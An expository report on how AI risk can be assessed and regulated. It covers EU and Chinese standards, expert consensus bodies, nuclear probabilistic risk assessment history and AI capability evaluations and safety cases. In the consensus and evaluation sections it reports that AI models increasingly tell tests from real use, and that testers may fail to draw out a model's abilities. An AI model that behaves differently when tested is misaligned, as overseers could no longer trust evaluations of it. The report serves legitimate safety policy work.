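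According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the JRC found that no other standards for EU product-safety law have to incorporate fundamental rights, so the organisations that assess conformity also face unfamiliar work. An earlier version of prEN 18228, quoted in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), suggested ways to verify controls for these risks, including consulting affected people and supervisory bodies, real-world tests and review by independent experts. The May 2026 draft's definition of verification no longer contains this list.

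### Test sizes and pass rates in China

China's GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on the security of generative AI services, took effect in November 2025 and sets the numbers that the European draft omits. It is formally a recommended standard. Its main thresholds are:

- for training data, reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable;
- for the service's answers, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable;
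- for questions the service should refuse, testers use at least 300, and it must refuse at least 95%;
- for harmless questions, testers also use at least 300, and it may refuse no more than 5%.

An official can check these numbers without understanding how the model works, and the limit on refusing harmless questions stops a company from passing by making its service refuse everything. The samples are also large enough to give a fairly precise estimate. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate on that question bank is about 88% to 92%.

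The numbers are a much weaker measure of risk, which also depends on how often people ask such questions, what they do with the answers and how severe the consequences are. A service can answer 15 of 300 questions it should have refused and still pass, and its score is the same whether those answers contain insults or working instructions for a weapon. If users sent the service a million such requests a day and the test rate held, it would answer 50,000 of them, while a small service with the same score would answer far fewer.

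The standard's list of risks also includes political content that the Chinese state prohibits, so an "acceptable" answer is not always safer for the user. Because companies build their own question banks, a score of 92% at one company may reflect worse performance than 91% at another. The standard provides a test and a pass mark, but turning the result into a risk estimate would also require a model of exposure and harm.

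### For and against process standards

China's pass rates apply to a single kind of product, whereas the European draft has to cover hiring tools, medical software and systems that control electricity grids. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a general standard cannot set meaningful thresholds for all of them, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to specify a process, families of methods and the evidence that companies must keep, and separate standards for each sector to add the thresholds.

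This approach is achievable because a committee can agree on a procedure even when it cannot agree on a number, and the procedure remains usable when the technology changes. It also produces records that an auditor can inspect. Even where nobody can estimate the probability of a failure, a standard can require companies to work through known types of failure, have independent teams attack the system, and release it in stages. Bisconti and Galisai address the objection that AI tests are hard to repeat because models can give different outputs to the same input. They answer that a standard can require the measured property, such as an error rate, to stay within stated limits when another laboratory repeats the test.

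The main objection is that a company can comply without producing good evidence of safety. The CV-screening provider could set its criterion at 10%, report harm per application, test 50 CVs and record a reason for each choice. An auditor checking only for completeness would find nothing missing. A stricter auditor could challenge the reasons, but the standard would offer little basis for deciding what the numbers should have been.

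*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection about robustness, a system's ability to keep performing well when conditions change. A company has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. A CV-screening tool might cope with spelling mistakes but fail on job titles translated from Polish. The existing international report on testing neural networks only gives an overview of methods, so providers have to interpret it and may make arbitrary choices, which the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards is meant to prevent.

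The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Tamponi and colleagues also want general standards with more specific ones beneath them. They would add a public repository of tests and benchmarks, open to contributions from providers, to keep methods current while a committee revises its text. The European draft allows for this second layer, since its introduction says other standards or regulations can require specific methods.

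For medical devices, ISO 14971 leaves acceptable risk to the manufacturer, but other standards set limits for particular hazards, such as the electric current that may leak from a device into a patient. Manufacturers also have decades of accident reports. A process standard such as ISO 14971 can work well in a field that already has tests, limits and data. Providers of CV-screening tools have much less of this to draw on, so the same process would give weaker assurance.

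More specific standards would still have to settle how much risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, preferred the European Parliament's amendments to the Commission's draft partly because the amendments made the value judgements more explicit. prEN 18228 leaves those judgements to the provider, which has to pay for a stricter limit but does not bear the risk that a looser one creates for job applicants. Written reasons and consultation make the provider's choice easier to criticise, but they do not remove this conflict of interest.

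Before a committee can responsibly require every provider to use a particular test, such as paired CVs, someone has to find out whether its results predict what happens to real applicants.

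## What scientific consensus can supply

Researchers could find out whether a test on paired CVs predicts what happens to real applicants. They could follow up people whom recruitment tools had rejected, compare the outcomes with the test results and publish the comparison. If other groups repeated the study on different tools and found the same, the results would justify trust in the test in a way that a committee vote could not.

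In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) counts evidence towards scientific consensus only if it comes from transparent, replicable and sound methods.

Other kinds of agreement can look like scientific consensus. A standards committee has consensus when no important stakeholder keeps objecting, which can happen without evidence. Majority opinion is a count of what people believe, whatever their reasons. A text that governments negotiate, such as a summit declaration, contains what all of them could accept, which may be less than scientists know. If someone shows that the paired-CV test fails for applicants with foreign names, scientists have a reason to withdraw their agreement, but a standard that requires the test stays in force until the committee revises it.

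### Facts, practices and techniques

Experts may agree on a fact, for example that many CV-screening tools penalise career breaks. They may agree that a practice is worthwhile, such as checking a tool for this before selling it. Or they may agree that a technique is valid, meaning that its results match reality well enough for the purpose.

Scientific consensus directly supplies an accepted technique only when scientists agree that the technique is valid. An authority that knows about the career-break problem and knows that checking for it is worthwhile still cannot tell whether a provider should use paired CVs, past hiring records or interviews with rejected applicants.

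Agreement on facts can rule out a technique. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use. Anyone who accepts this has reason to distrust techniques that use a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in real use. Experts are likely to agree that some techniques fail before they agree on which ones work, because one serious flaw is enough to discredit a technique, while showing that it works takes many successful trials.

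### What the assessment bodies have produced

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain started the *International AI Safety Report* to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists the risk-management practices that the edition highlights: threat modelling (working out who could cause harm and how), evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and incident reporting. Each of these covers a range of methods, so two companies could use all three and still produce risk estimates that can't be compared.

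The edition also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so it is better evidence of what researchers have published than of what they agree on. Bommasani similarly calls the 2025 edition the best available synthesis of evidence but argues that no proper mechanism existed for forming a consensus.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a sensible precaution, but an estimate of the risk's probability is still missing.

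The Singapore Consensus does claim agreement, on a different subject. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe it as a scientific consensus on what researchers should study. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. The priorities for risk assessment include:

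- uplift studies, which measure how much a model increases what a would-be attacker can do;
- practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, to go with those studies;
- evaluations that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it;
- secure infrastructure for carrying out evaluations.

Experts put a method on such a list because it needs more work, so the list is closer to a catalogue of missing techniques than of accepted ones. However, Casper and Mindermann describe the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse imagery as comparatively mature, with standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. A standards committee could do useful work there immediately. But most of the tools they list for this problem, such as data filters and watermarks, reduce or detect the harm rather than estimate its risk.

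The United Nations General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025 to write an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel's 40 members published their first findings on 1 July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). They affirm broad agreement with the text, though no member has to endorse every point.

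The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* records agreement mainly on the limits of risk assessment. It calls evaluation and measurement "critically underdeveloped" and finds that existing evaluations misjudge the risks of AI agents, which are systems that act for people with little supervision. It also lists the conditions under which AI could help someone cause a pandemic among the questions that science cannot yet answer with confidence. Its most useful positive finding for a regulator is that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, instead of the model alone. This finding narrows the choice of technique but does not settle it. According to the report's web page, the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

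The EU's Scientific Panel has the closest legal link to regulation. Article 68 of the AI Act requires its experts to be independent of AI providers, and the Commission's implementing rules of March 2025 allow up to 60 members. The panel advises the AI Office on which models pose systemic risk and can alert it to specific dangers. It also helps develop tools and methods for evaluating what general-purpose models can do, including benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks).

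If the AI Office adopted an evaluation method on the panel's advice, providers could reasonably expect the Office to accept it. But the mandate refers to evaluating capabilities, and a capability score is only one input to an estimate of probability and severity. The panel also has no formal role in disputes over the state of the art, though Eder and colleagues have proposed giving it one.

### What two surveys of experts measured

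Surveys have found much more agreement than these reports contain. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked specialists what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 responded. They rated 50 statements, and 98% agreed at least somewhat that these companies should assess risks before deployment, evaluate dangerous capabilities and have third parties audit their models.

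Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, objected that this survey had concentrated on artificial general intelligence and had not collected the experts' reasons. They asked 76 experts about 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The share who agreed that a measure would be effective varied with the risk:

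| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Limits on intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% |

The researchers chose the experts for their contributions to the field, so the percentages do not describe AI researchers in general. Only six people (7.9% of the sample) worked in industry, compared with about 30 each from universities and non-profit organisations. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

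Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because companies and legislators have adopted many of the practices. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the AI Act and SB 53 legally require the largest developers to assess risk. But the UN panel found in July 2026 that developers still set their own risk thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside verification.

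Even unanimous support for risk assessment would not identify a technique. Uuk and colleagues described the measure as a "comprehensive" assessment that covers foreseeable misuse and includes evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Respondents could agree with that while imagining quite different techniques. Uuk and colleagues also assumed that companies would carry out each measure well, under competent regulators. This is a reasonable way to compare 27 measures, but it presupposes that a good technique exists, so support for the measure is not evidence that any particular technique works.

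### When a regulator should defer to experts

A regulator cannot repeat every study and often lacks the expertise to judge one. If scientists did agree that a technique was valid, the argument for accepting their verdict would depend on four premises:

- **Competence:** they understand the subject well enough to judge the technique.
- **Independence:** they reached their conclusions separately, without pressure from anyone who benefits.
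- **Shared evidence:** they could all examine the evidence that matters.
- **Openness to correction:** they would change their minds if new evidence contradicted them.

Each premise is harder to satisfy for advanced AI than for a kettle.

#### Competence

Estimating the risk that a model helps someone release a pathogen takes knowledge of laboratories, attackers and epidemics as well as of the model. Machine-learning researchers are experts on only part of this. If a thousand of them endorse a technique for estimating the risk, a regulator has good evidence that it correctly measures what information the model can provide, but little evidence that it predicts the number of victims. The regulator would also need biologists, security specialists and risk analysts to agree on the parts of the technique that fall within their expertise.

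#### Independence and company funding

Agreement among several people is strong evidence only if they do not all depend on the same source. Suppose that each of three experts judges correctly, 80% of the time, whether a technique works. If their judgements are independent, the probability that all three approve a technique that doesn't work is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If two of them simply trust the third, it is 20%.

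Company money can create this kind of dependence. Bommasani notes that AI companies employ many of the participants and leaders of the main AI research conference, which also relies on the companies for funding. Funding can affect even honest researchers, because it also influences which questions they study. The companies have an interest in cheap techniques that produce reassuring results. As with standards committees, declaring interests and including enough outsiders is more practical than excluding the companies' employees.

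The assessment bodies also overlap. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. When the UN panel states that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, it cites the *International AI Safety Report*. A regulator who finds this statement in both places should not count it as two independent findings, though it may well be true and none of this is improper.

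#### Shared evidence and privileged access

According to the United Nations report, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. If a company tried a technique on ten models, found that it predicted their later behaviour in six cases, and published only those six, every outside expert could read the results carefully and still wrongly agree that the technique works.

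heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises that report's finding that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency. Privileged access also creates a conflict with the independence premise, because the people with the most evidence usually work for the developers. An outside researcher could gain access by signing a confidentiality agreement, but would then be unable to show colleagues the evidence.

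Models whose weights anyone can download offer a partial solution. Researchers can test a technique on them without a company's permission, and others can repeat the work. Casper and Mindermann put these models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, depending on the capability. A technique that worked on last year's open models might therefore fail on a newer system that is better at recognising tests. Even so, there would need to be a very good explanation for accepting a technique that had failed on the open models.

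#### Correction and speed

Scientists correct a consensus by publishing new results, which takes time. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete had doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow threefold to eightfold in the year between two annual reports. Researchers might validate a technique properly, but only for models that few people still use.

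AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explains that the report was supplemented with shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report. Faster publication helps to circulate findings but does not speed up the studies themselves. A regulator could therefore accept a technique only for a stated range of models and require new evidence for models outside that range.

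The same report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting can leave people unprotected. Scientific consensus is therefore a good reason to accept a technique, but a lack of consensus does not justify requiring no analysis at all.

### The comparison with climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988, is the best-known attempt to organise scientific consensus for governments. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a scientific bureau selects the authors, balancing expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. Where they remain uncertain, they use terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. They can also describe competing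 interpretations.

This procedure would suit disputes about AI risk, but climate scientists have evidence that AI researchers lack. Climate scientists can run a model from a past date and compare its results with more than a century of temperature records, so they can agree on how well the model works as well as on what it predicts. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. AI systems, unlike the climate, may also behave differently when they are being measured.

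Critics of the IPCC argue that seeking consensus favours outcomes that scientists can quantify and plays down extreme ones. The IPCC's 2007 numerical projections of sea-level rise, for instance, left out rapid changes in ice flow because scientists did not understand the process well enough. Bommasani acknowledges this criticism and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A technique that everyone accepted might therefore leave out the harms that worry regulators most, and a company could use it correctly and still report a low total risk.

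#### Political pressure

Governments review the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the evidence, but a veto gives less protection against omissions. In 2014 governments removed charts of emissions by countries' income group from one summary, but the charts stayed in the full report. The underlying chapters are therefore a better guide to what the scientists agreed on.

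The UN's AI panel had full discretion over its preliminary report, so political pressure has mainly affected its creation and membership. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records a 117 to 2 vote in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine, which abstained, alleged that Russia's nominee had a potential conflict of interest through links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United Kingdom supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

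The American objection matters more for AI than for a field with public data. Many of the leading developers are American companies, and a panel their government opposes may find it harder to obtain their unpublished results.

### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani proposes that researchers build consensus at NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. The proposal predates the UN panel. Bommasani argues that government summits are too political for the task and that an existing scientific community would have more legitimacy.

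The conference would start with small trials: a standing working group that meets throughout the year, a special track for papers that compare conflicting evidence, and debates with surveys of participants before and after the event. One suggested subject is which evaluations are valid, reliable and affordable enough to count as state of the art. Another, on which researchers disagree, is whether the computing power used to train a model is a good threshold for deciding which models to regulate.

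Bommasani argues that choosing trustworthy evaluations is a scientific question, and that peer review already influences which findings people trust. This is a reply to researchers who would object that policy is not the conference's business. The reply to those who would say AI researchers are too divided is that people who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on better measurements, or on what to measure. For example, experts broadly agree that the risk of releasing a model openly should be judged by how much it adds to existing risks, though they disagree about how much that is. An analyst can learn from this agreement which quantity to estimate, but not how to estimate it.

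The working group is the most promising part of the proposal because it could examine whether particular evaluations are valid, a question none of the published reports has settled. The surveys would measure only opinion, and most respondents would lack training in risk analysis. The working group would need members from other fields, public declarations of interests, and access to results that companies do not publish.

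Experts might still fail to agree on a technique. Bommasani argues that even this could be useful, because if experts could not name a single biosecurity evaluation they all trusted, researchers would know what to work on, and legislators would know not to assume one exists when writing a law.

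## How nuclear regulators came to accept probabilistic risk assessment

American nuclear regulators once had no estimate of accident probability that their own experts trusted. They now accept probabilistic risk assessment, a technique that produces such estimates by breaking a possible accident into smaller failures, estimating how likely each one is and combining the results. Acceptance took about 30 years, during which the regulator partly disowned the technique's first major application.

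### Early estimates

The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until 1975, mostly did not use probabilities. Its engineers listed credible accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, and required every plant to have equipment that could cope with them, an approach known as deterministic regulation. In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. Wellock (2021), the regulator's historian, writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that experts guessed the chance was about one in a million per reactor per year, but the commission admitted that nobody knew. Bartel (2016) adds in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that someone could calculate it.

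Later estimates of accident risk were no more convincing. At the end of the 1960s, General Electric put the odds of an accident in which a reactor fails to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion, but the regulator's staff thought that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts.

### Event trees and fault trees

In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead a new study. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who recruited him, wondered whether they dared to start "till we really know how".

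Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure and moves forwards, branching on whether each safety system works. A fault tree traces the failure of one of those systems back to the smaller faults that could cause it. No commercial reactor core had melted, but engineers had records of smaller faults, such as pumps that did not start.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a small cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation, and that the core melts if emergency cooling then fails. Cooling fails if two pumps both fail to start, or if the valve they share sticks shut. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts and the valve once in 10,000. In the fault tree, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of faults that must occur together and adds those of faults that are each sufficient:

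(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.0001 = 0.0002.

In the event tree, the analyst multiplies this by the frequency of the break:

0.001 × 0.0002 = 0.0000002 per year,

or one melted core in 5 million years of operation.

As in the kettle example, this assumes that the faults are independent. If one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance error that disables both pumps, they fail together about 11 times as often, and a melted core becomes about six times as likely. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single error a common-cause failure.

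A missing branch can cause a larger error. If operators misread an instrument and switch the pumps off in one break out of 100, the core melts about once in 90,000 years, more than 50 times as often as originally estimated. An analyst who had not thought of that possibility would not find the error by checking the arithmetic.

### The 1975 study and its reviewers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in January 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) that year. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team analysed two plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. It estimated that its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. The team acknowledged that it could not prove it had considered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely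 that it had missed an important one. It left society to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

The study's executive summary was less cautious. It compared the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people with the chance that a meteor would kill as many. In 1977, after complaints from Congress that the summary was misleading, the NRC appointed seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it and others had not been involved.

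Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the technique separately from the way Rasmussen's team had applied it. They considered fault trees and event trees sound because they were "just an implementation of logic". But they found that the team had too little data on many failures, had used some incorrect statistical methods and had not dealt adequately with failures that share a common cause. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated error range was too narrow.

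Even the industry's side agreed on that point. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* compared the review with earlier ones by the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's estimates were most likely 12 times too high, but that the study's range of error was 13 times too narrow.

The reviewers accepted that expert judgement could be reliable when it rested on experience. They pointed out that betting odds predict horse races well over the long run because the people who set them have a lot of experience. Nobody had comparable experience of core meltdowns. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that anyone could use the technique to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. Only a few hundred reactor-years were on record, and that record could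 not rule out one meltdown every few hundred reactor-years.

The group also called the study "inscrutable". The study's calculations were so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check them, and its staff had evaded some valid criticisms.

### A partial withdrawal

In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and called the overall estimate of accident risk unreliable. In the same statement, it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment.

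These positions were compatible because the NRC distinguished between uses of the technique. Its staff could use it to compare designs or accident sequences, but they could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis. They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Errors matter less in comparisons. If an analyst underestimates pump failures by half in two similar designs, both results are wrong, but the safer design will usually still have the lower estimated risk.

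### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The 1975 study had found that small leaks of this kind were more important than engineers had thought. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the NRC had focused on large breaks and paid too little attention to small ones.

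The accident helped restore the study's credibility, although the study had been only partly right. Bartel explains that the analysts had not identified a sequence in which operators switched off the pumps, and that they had analysed a different reactor design.

A single accident could not confirm WASH-1400's probability estimates. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found that the study's probability for a release like the one at Three Mile Island was consistent with an accident after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation, but this is a weak test. If a core melts on average once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in 400 reactor-years is about 2%. If the true rate is five times higher, the chance is about 10%, so the accident was, if anything, evidence for the higher rate.

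Its greater effect was on policy. The NRC wrote in *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) that both major investigations of the accident had recommended using the technique more widely to supplement the traditional rules.

### From plant studies to an accepted standard

Over the next decade, researchers worked on the study's gaps, especially fires, earthquakes and human error. The NRC analysed five plants using 15 years of new research and operating data, and formed a committee of American and foreign experts to review the work. The results were similar to those of 1975, though they suggested the plants were somewhat safer. The NRC also had operators examine their own plants for weaknesses, which spread the technique across the industry.

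As the technique came into wider use, advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that its staff applied it unevenly, and the NRC set up a working group in 1991 in response, according to *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1994). In the 1995 policy statement, the NRC committed itself to using the technique more in all its work, as far as methods and data allowed. But it conceded that the operators' studies were not yet a complete basis for decisions, and encouraged the industry to standardise its methods, assumptions and level of detail.

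The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a professional body that writes standards, published a standard for probabilistic risk assessment in 2002. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with Regulatory Guide 1.200, which it first issued for trial use under the title *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2004). In a revised version, the NRC (2007) endorsed the society's standard "with certain objections", so it could use the society's work without accepting the parts it considered weak.

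If an operator follows the current guide, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities*, the NRC's staff do not need to review the operator's basic analysis in depth. They concentrate on its key assumptions and on concerns raised by the peer reviewers who have already examined it. This is acceptance in the legal sense, but its scope is narrow. The guide describes one acceptable approach, not the only one, and covers only light-water reactors, the common type cooled by ordinary water. The equivalent guide for other reactors, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), is still for trial use.

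### Accident causes that the estimates missed

The estimates were still incomplete after regulators accepted them. Before the 2002 industry standard, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that plant studies assumed no damage from ageing and too few mistakes by workers. It also objected that the studies left out spent fuel and that the NRC set no minimum standards for the calculations. The industry standard dealt with the last complaint, but analysts who follow it can still miss branches. Lewis and colleagues had warned that no event tree or fault tree can be mathematically complete.

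Fire is an example. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected 628 cables important to safety. The study published that October still treated fires as a negligible part of overall risk, and the reviewers were not convinced.

At Fukushima in 2011, emergency power survived an earthquake, but an unusually large tsunami then disabled it and three cores melted. Probabilistic risk assessment can include such events, and the NRC had analysed accidents from earthquakes and floods two decades earlier. But the result depends on whether analysts include the right event and how well they estimate its frequency.

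Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers and later the NRC's head of research, takes a more favourable view. Bartel reports him as arguing, 40 years later, that the 1975 study missed no important accident sequence. This is generous, given what the study missed about the Three Mile Island accident, unless one counts only broad types of accident.

A better justification is that the NRC accepted probabilistic risk assessment as one input to its decisions. Its 1995 policy kept the deterministic rules and the principle of defence in depth, under which safety should not depend on any single element of a plant. At Three Mile Island, the containment building prevented a significant release of radiation even though the study had missed the sequence of events in the accident.

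This defence has a limit, because the NRC also lets operators use risk estimates to argue for removing requirements that seem unnecessarily strict. One commenter on the 1995 policy feared a bias towards deregulation. When the NRC removes a requirement because of a risk estimate, safety depends more on that estimate being right.

### Which conditions advanced AI meets

| What helped in nuclear power | Position for advanced AI |
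|---|---|
| Independent reviewers examined a complete published study | Partly met: expert panels exist, but developers mostly choose what evidence to share |
| Operating data accumulated over decades | Lacking for catastrophic harms |
| Analysts used the same basic technique at many plants | Partly met: companies assess many models, but with different methods |
| Peer reviewers checked each plant's analysis | Mostly lacking |
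| The regulator could accept a standard with exceptions | Partly met: the EU has this power for harmonised standards, but none yet covers advanced models |

Independent review would be the quickest of these to improve. Lewis and colleagues could find specific mistakes because they had the study's calculations and the cooperation of the NRC and the industry. Summaries like those SB 53 requires would not let reviewers do the same. A developer could give a group of critics and supporters one full risk analysis, including its assumptions and failed tests, and let them publish their conclusions.

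The power to make exceptions helps a regulator only if its staff can recognise a weak clause. The NRC had its own research office and trained its staff in probabilistic risk assessment, whereas the European Commission has not yet built comparable expertise in estimating AI risk.

Operating data will be the hardest to obtain, partly because catastrophes are rare. A pump's past failures are a fair guide to how similar pumps will perform, so records from one plant can help analysts at another. Records from one AI model may help less with the next, because the new model may have new abilities and people may use it for different purposes.

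*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, identifies a more basic difference. Nuclear engineers can specify and bound the ways a plant might fail, but general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended environments, where nobody can list the failures in advance with similar confidence.

The NRC requires a separate guide even for a different type of reactor, so a developer that applied fault trees to an AI model could not rely on the technique's record in nuclear power alone. Researchers who adapt it will need evidence that it works on AI.

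## Techniques proposed for advanced AI

Nuclear analysts calculate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI analysts cannot simply copy this method, because a modern AI model does not easily divide into small parts with known failure rates and may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. Most techniques for advanced AI therefore start from what a model can do. Some assess only these capabilities, while others also trace how they could lead to harm and estimate how much harm to expect.

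| Technique | Output | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation with a threshold | Whether a model has reached a level of ability defined as dangerous | Most leading developers |
| Safety case | A structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in part |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | A report card of risk levels | Offered to developers, evaluators and regulators as a workbook |
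| Scenario-based estimation | A range for the expected harm per year | Researchers, so far mainly on cyberattacks |
| Bayesian network | The probability that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable | Researchers, as a proposal |

### Capability evaluations with thresholds

A company first describes a level of ability it considers dangerous and the safeguards it will add if a model reaches that level. It then tests each new model. In cybersecurity, testers may ask the model factual questions, let it attack a simulated network, or set "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which it must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. If the model reaches the dangerous level in testing, the company adds the safeguards or holds the model back.

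Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared companies' published cyber thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Microsoft's includes "meaningful uplift" to an attacker of low to medium skill, which two testers could interpret differently. The threshold from Magic, a smaller developer, is more exact and includes a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities. OpenAI also once proposed a number, a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks, but later removed it for reasons Jackson and colleagues could not establish.

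They also object that many companies compare a new model with existing AI models, not with a world without AI. If each new model leads to 10% more successful attacks than the last, and the company considers a 10% increase acceptable, then every model is acceptable, even though the number of attacks more than doubles after eight models.

Another difficulty is that tests establish only the minimum a model can do. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that testers often cannot tell whether a model that fails a test lacks the ability or whether they have not found the right way to bring it out. Even a perfect test would measure only a source of risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that capability thresholds apply to what models can do, not to the risk itself. A company that adds a safeguard therefore cannot say how much it has reduced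 the risk.

These critics still rely on capability evaluations. Jackson and colleagues expect these evaluations to remain among the most important inputs to any risk threshold. Murray and colleagues build their own method on benchmarks because these are cheap, automated and reusable, whereas a study of how much one model helps people is expensive and soon out of date. A capability threshold also lets a company act before anyone has agreed on an estimate of the harm.

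For a regulator, a crossed threshold is good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, while an uncrossed one is weaker evidence that it does not. The regulator does not learn from either result how many people would use the ability or how much damage they would do.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of the term and reports that most work on structured scenarios in AI safety has focused on safety cases.

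The developer starts with the conclusion it wants to defend and breaks it into claims that evidence can support. Researchers have published a template for an "inability argument" about cyberattacks, which concludes that a model is safe because it cannot do enough to be dangerous. An argument of this kind might consist of four claims:

- these are the attackers, methods and targets that matter;
- a model that could help such attackers would pass these tests;
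- the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could;
- the model failed the tests.

Some researchers attach a probability to each claim. If a developer is 95% confident in each of four independent claims, its confidence in all of them together is 0.95⁴, or 81%. With 20 claims, it would be only 36%. Murray and colleagues observe that high confidence in the conclusion therefore requires extremely high confidence in every claim.

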